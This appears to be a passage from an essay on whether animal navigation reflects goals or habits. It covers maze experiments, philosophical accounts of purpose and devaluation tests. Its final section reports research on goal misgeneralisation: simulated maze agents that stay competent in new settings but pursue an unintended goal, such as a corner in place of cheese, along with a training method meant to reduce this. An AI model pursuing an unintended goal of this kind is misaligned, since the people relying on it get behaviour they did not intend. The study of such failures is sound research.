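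The word "goal" also has two meanings. In *A map of spatial navigation for neuroscience*, Parra-Barrero, Vijayabaskaran and colleagues (2023) treat a goal as a set of points in space that navigation takes as input. A rat that has stored the platform's coordinates has a goal in this sense. In research on goal-directed action, a goal is an outcome that the animal expects and currently wants. Repairing the third step for the first meaning would not establish that the rat has a goal in the second sense.

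### Varied means and a single end

The inference still has a good deal in its favour, because reaching one end by different means has long counted as a mark of purpose. *Cognitive Ethology*, an overview of research on animal minds, recounts an older list of such marks, including a tendency to take the easiest route to a goal and persistence in getting there. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett objected in 1976 that we can apply the first mark only if we already know the goal. In a maze this is less of a problem than it sounds, because an experimenter can guess the goal from some of the rat's runs and check the guess against others.

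Even infants expect this kind of flexibility. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) describes an experiment in which nine-month-olds repeatedly watched a small circle approach a large one by jumping over a rectangle. After the experimenters removed the rectangle, the infants looked longer if the small circle jumped as before than if it took a new, straight path. They had apparently expected the shorter route. The circle was a computer animation and had no goal, so the inference comes easily even when it is false. But the infants' expectation was sensible, because something heading for a goal should change its path when an obstacle disappears.

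A goal also explains new routes simply, because a rat that has one stored destination and can work out a course to it does not need a separate learned direction for every region of the pool. However, simplicity is a weak reason to prefer one account when both predict the same run. Suppose a rat with a stored destination heads the right way 88 per cent of the time. A rat with a place habit may do equally well in a region where it has practised, so a correct choice there favours neither account. In a region it has never visited, the rat with place habits has no preference among the eight directions of the actor-critic model and is right one time in eight. A correct choice there is about seven times as likely if the rat has a stored destination, and correct choices in three unfamiliar regions are about 350 times as likely.

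The number of starting points matters less than whether the rat has practised in the places where it must choose. In the plus-maze the opposite start is new, but the rat chooses at a junction it knows well. The calculation also assumes that habits do not carry over to unfamiliar regions. They may if the new views resemble old ones, which would reduce the ratio. Even a ratio of 350 to 1 would favour a stored location over a set of place habits without showing that the rat wanted anything there.

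### Moving because the movement is needed

Charles Taylor made the best-known philosophical case for purpose in animal learning in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). He held that explaining behaviour by a purpose means saying that the animal does something because, in its situation, a certain end requires that action. He thought research on how animals find their way favoured such explanations, and he gave weight to detour problems, in which practice seemed to help an animal see the solution. But he thought the wider choice between purpose and mechanism was an empirical question that the evidence had not yet settled.

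Bennett based his own theory of goals on Taylor's idea, and placed belief and desire within that theory. Roughly, an animal has a goal if, over a range of situations, it makes whichever movement would bring that goal about. A rat with place habits seems to fit this description throughout a familiar pool. For example, it swims south-west wherever doing so would take it to the platform.

A rat with place habits does swim south-west from a given place, but not because that would take it to the platform now. If the experimenter moves the platform, the rat immediately needs to make a different movement, but it still makes the old one. To find out whether a rat has place habits or is pursuing a goal, we must change the movement it needs to make while keeping the stimuli the same. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, warns that single cases of behaviour are impossible to interpret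 and that we have to study classes of sensory input. Even ten starting points around a fixed platform may not be enough to tell the two apart, because a rat with place habits may have had rewarded practice from every one of them.

B. F. Skinner, the behaviourist, would have said that such a habit already has a purpose. He called operant behaviour, meaning behaviour shaped by its past consequences, "essentially the field of purpose". Jon Ringen (1976), in *Explanation, Teleology, and Operant Behaviorism*, uses Taylor's analysis both to give this claim limited support and to dispute Taylor's view that behaviourist research programmes share a mechanistic outlook. Skinner had a point, in that the rat swims south-west only because doing so used to bring it to the platform, and a full explanation has to mention this. But this history explains how the rat acquired the habit, and does not show that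 the rat expects the platform on today's swim or that it would swim elsewhere if it no longer wanted to get out of the water.

### Belief and desire as separate requirements

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend a stricter standard they had proposed in 1990. They require experiments to show that an animal's action depends on both a desire for the outcome and an instrumental belief that the action produces that outcome before they accept that the animal acts on its beliefs and desires.

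Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, explains that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it believes, and vice versa. A rat that runs west might want pellets and believe that running west leads to them, or it might want to avoid a bright lamp and believe that the west arm is dark. Watching it run west from more starting points would not separate these explanations. Devaluing the pellets changes only the desire, and a contingency test changes only what the rat should believe, so neither test is enough alone.

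Heyes and Dickinson relied mostly on the second kind of test, the omission schedule, in which an animal gets a reward only if it does not make a certain response. Wayne Hershberger used one with chicks, which lost a food bowl by approaching it and could reach it by moving away. They kept approaching and got the food about 30 per cent of the time. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff suggested that this might be often enough for a chick to keep believing that approaching works.

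Heyes and Dickinson reply with the record of a single pigeon. A small visual stimulus had always signalled food, so the bird pecked at it. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. Once the pecking died out, food followed the stimulus again, and the pecking resumed. The bird completed this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking produced food, the food it received when it didn't peck should have corrected that belief, but the food restored the pecking instead.

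The pattern fits Pavlovian approach very well. This matters for place learning because Pavlovian approach can also lead an animal to one place from many directions. One pigeon is a small sample, but Heyes and Dickinson describe such cycles as typical of omission schedules.

Their standard can also produce false negatives. Dickinson and Dawson found in the late 1980s that switching rats from hunger to thirst changed how they worked for sucrose solution, but only if the rats had previously consumed both the solution and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter testing rats without that experience would have seen no change and might have concluded that the rats had no desire for the solution.

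Heyes and Dickinson apply the same reasoning to cognitive maps. We could know that a bee's map represents something to the bee only if the map can control behaviour that makes sense given what it represents. Well-adapted behaviour does not show this, because evolution can produce reactions that look rational in an animal's normal surroundings. Long training can do the same in a maze, so we can learn little about how a rat chooses from its success under the conditions it was trained in.

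### How far the stimulus-response reply can stretch

An S-R theorist can accept all the runs in step 1 and reply that the means vary because the stimuli vary. This reply works for familiar places and even for some detours. If a rat bumps into a small barrier and happens to slip round it, the places on the other side trigger their usual movements and the rat continues to the platform.

This reply is less convincing when the rat must first move away from the food to reach it. Suppose the rat enters a new dead end and has to take five steps away from the food to get out. Its habit favours moving towards the food, and at the strength used in the earlier examples, the probability of stepping away is only 0.12 each time. The rat would take all five steps in a row about once in 40,000 attempts. If it backed out promptly on its first encounter with the dead end, that would be hard to explain by place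 habits alone. One could add another habit, such as following walls after a collision, but that habit would have to lead out of the dead end the experimenter had built.

One-trial relocation causes a similar difficulty. Rats in the delayed-matching task swim quickly to a platform they have found only once in its new position. An S-R theorist could treat the memory of today's platform position as part of the stimulus, so that the rat learns a direction for each combination of current place and platform position. With 100 recognisable places and eight platform positions, the rat would have to learn 800 directions. If the platform then moved to a ninth position, the rat would have no learned direction to it from any of the 100 places.

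A controller could avoid the blanks by learning a general rule that takes both locations as inputs and gives a direction. Vijayabaskaran and colleagues describe an artificial agent, built by Banino and colleagues in 2018, that works somewhat like this. The agent received an extra input, which was the activity its grid units had shown when it reached the goal. These units encode position, and the agent navigated much less well without this input. An S-R account with such a rule includes a representation of the destination. The agent therefore has a goal in the spatial sense, though it need not choose by the current value of what is there.

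### Five kinds of control and five tests

Butterfill points out in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* that "response behaviour" is at first sight a mixed category, covering reflexes, learned responses to stimuli and some instrumental actions. We should therefore not expect one test to distinguish all of it from purposive action.

The five tests below concern a rat that has learned to run from the south arm of a plus-maze to pellets in the west arm.

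- **Opposite start:** the rat starts from the north for the first time.
- **Devaluation:** the pellets become worthless to the rat in its home cage, and it then runs without reward.
- **Reversed contingency:** a tray carries a pellet from the west arm to the junction, but only if the rat holds back from entering that arm.
- **Relocated reward:** the experimenter moves the pellets to the east arm and places the rat once at the end of each arm before its next run.
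- **New barrier:** the experimenter blocks the west arm and opens a tunnel to its food box from the end of the east arm. The rat explores both changes from the far ends before it returns to the junction.

The rat starts from the south in every test except the first. The table shows the rat's first choice in each test, except in the reversed contingency test, where it shows the pattern over many trials. An asterisk marks a prediction that needs an added assumption.

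| What controls the choice | Opposite start | Devaluation | Reversed contingency | Relocated reward | New barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn habit | East | Still west | Slowly stops going west* | Still west | Still west |
| Place habit | West* | Still west | Slowly stops going west* | Still west | Still west |
| Pavlovian approach | West* | No longer favours west* | Keeps returning to the west | East* | West* |
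| Successor representation | West* | No longer favours west* | Stops going west* | East* | Still west |
| Model-based control | West* | No longer favours west* | Stops going west* | East* | East* |

To reach the same place from the opposite start, the rat must still recognise the junction or the view from it. It must also store its movements as directions in the room, except in Pavlovian approach. A model-based rat that plans in left and right turns can go east.

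The devaluation column assumes that the rat links the west arm with pellets in particular and uses their current value.

Under the reversed contingency, a habit that depends on reward fades because runs to the west go unrewarded, while a habit that grows by repetition alone would not fade in this way. The last two controllers must be able to learn the consequences of both holding back and moving.

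When the pellets move, a rat that uses a successor representation or model-based control can choose the east arm only if it has been there before and knows that the junction leads to it. The model-based rat also needs this knowledge to use the tunnel. Pavlovian approach changes after one placement only if that placement is enough to change what each view signals. It draws the rat towards the barrier only if the rat can still see the view that signals pellets.

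No single test in the table distinguishes goal-directed control from all the alternatives. Devaluation separates habits from the other three kinds of control, but a rat relying on Pavlovian approach would also pass that test. Reversing the contingency reveals Pavlovian approach, but a rat with a habit may eventually stop going west because its runs go unrewarded. A rat that passed both tests would meet Heyes and Dickinson's two requirements much more convincingly than one that had only reached the same place from several directions. The barrier tests only whether the rat can incorporate new knowledge of the route.

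The predictions for habits also assume that the rat learns nothing about the maze while away from it, which need not be true. Khamassi and Humphries note that a model-based controller can train a model-free one, and Vijayabaskaran and colleagues describe models that do this with imagined experience. If a rat mentally rehearsed its runs in the home cage after the pellets had lost their value, its stored preference for west could weaken before it next entered the maze. It would then pass the devaluation test even though it used only stored preferences at the junction. Its behaviour would still depend on knowledge of the outcome, but it would have used that knowledge earlier, during rehearsal.

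### Artificial agents in new mazes

The same ambiguity arises over what an artificial agent has learned. Vijayabaskaran and colleagues argue that the best evidence comes from testing whether its behaviour carries over to new starting points, new goal locations and changed surroundings. Such tests can rule out that the agent has memorised a series of steps or learned to reach only one location. They can also show that an agent that seems to be heading for a visible object is relying on lighting or distant cues. These tests reveal spatial knowledge, but they do not change the value of what the agent finds.

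Langosco et al. (2022) and Shah et al. (2022) introduced the term "goal misgeneralisation" for agents that remain competent in new situations but behave as if pursuing an unintended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese. During training the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" nearly always produce the same moves. The two rules produce different moves only when the cheese is elsewhere, much as place and response strategies do when a rat starts from the opposite arm.

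They prove that ordinary training may not determine whether the mouse learns to pursue the cheese or the corner. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of the training mazes, and scores run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that allows a shortfall of that size may produce such a mouse. If the cheese is away from the corner in nearly all later mazes, and ignoring it lowers the score by 0.5 each time, the same mouse loses about 0.5 on average. An alternative is to keep training on the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. In their experiments this was more reliable than training on randomly generated mazes, although some agents still ignored the cheese.

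A mouse that finds the corner of an unfamiliar maze must be responding to the layout rather than repeating turns or following a direction stored for each square, because the walls are in different places. In the formal setting, a goal is a reward function, which scores what the mouse does, and a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action from the maze and the current state. The reward function is not an input to the policy. If the researchers changed the value of the cheese or the corner after training, without changing anything the mouse could observe, it would choose in exactly the same way. The mouse can therefore adapt its route to a new maze and still fail a devaluation test.

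Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, study the question using objects instead of locations. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a new maze each time. Some agents then trained on a second object. For the main analysis, Brown and Young gave 108 agents a choice between two objects in each of 276 combinations, many of which the agents had never seen.

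The choices were largely coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the difference between two scores determined how often the agent would choose one object over the other. On this assumption, an agent that chose A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C equally often should choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to some pairs of objects correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs.

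An agent can be coherent in this way without knowing or wanting an outcome. The choice rule in the actor-critic model has the same mathematical form, but it uses the difference between two stored preferences instead of the difference between two scores. An agent that had only learned to approach each object with a certain strength would therefore be perfectly coherent by this measure.

Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned less about the second object's new feature, which resembles blocking between landmarks. An agent could keep heading for the first object either because it still has an old goal or because it has a leftover tendency to approach that object.
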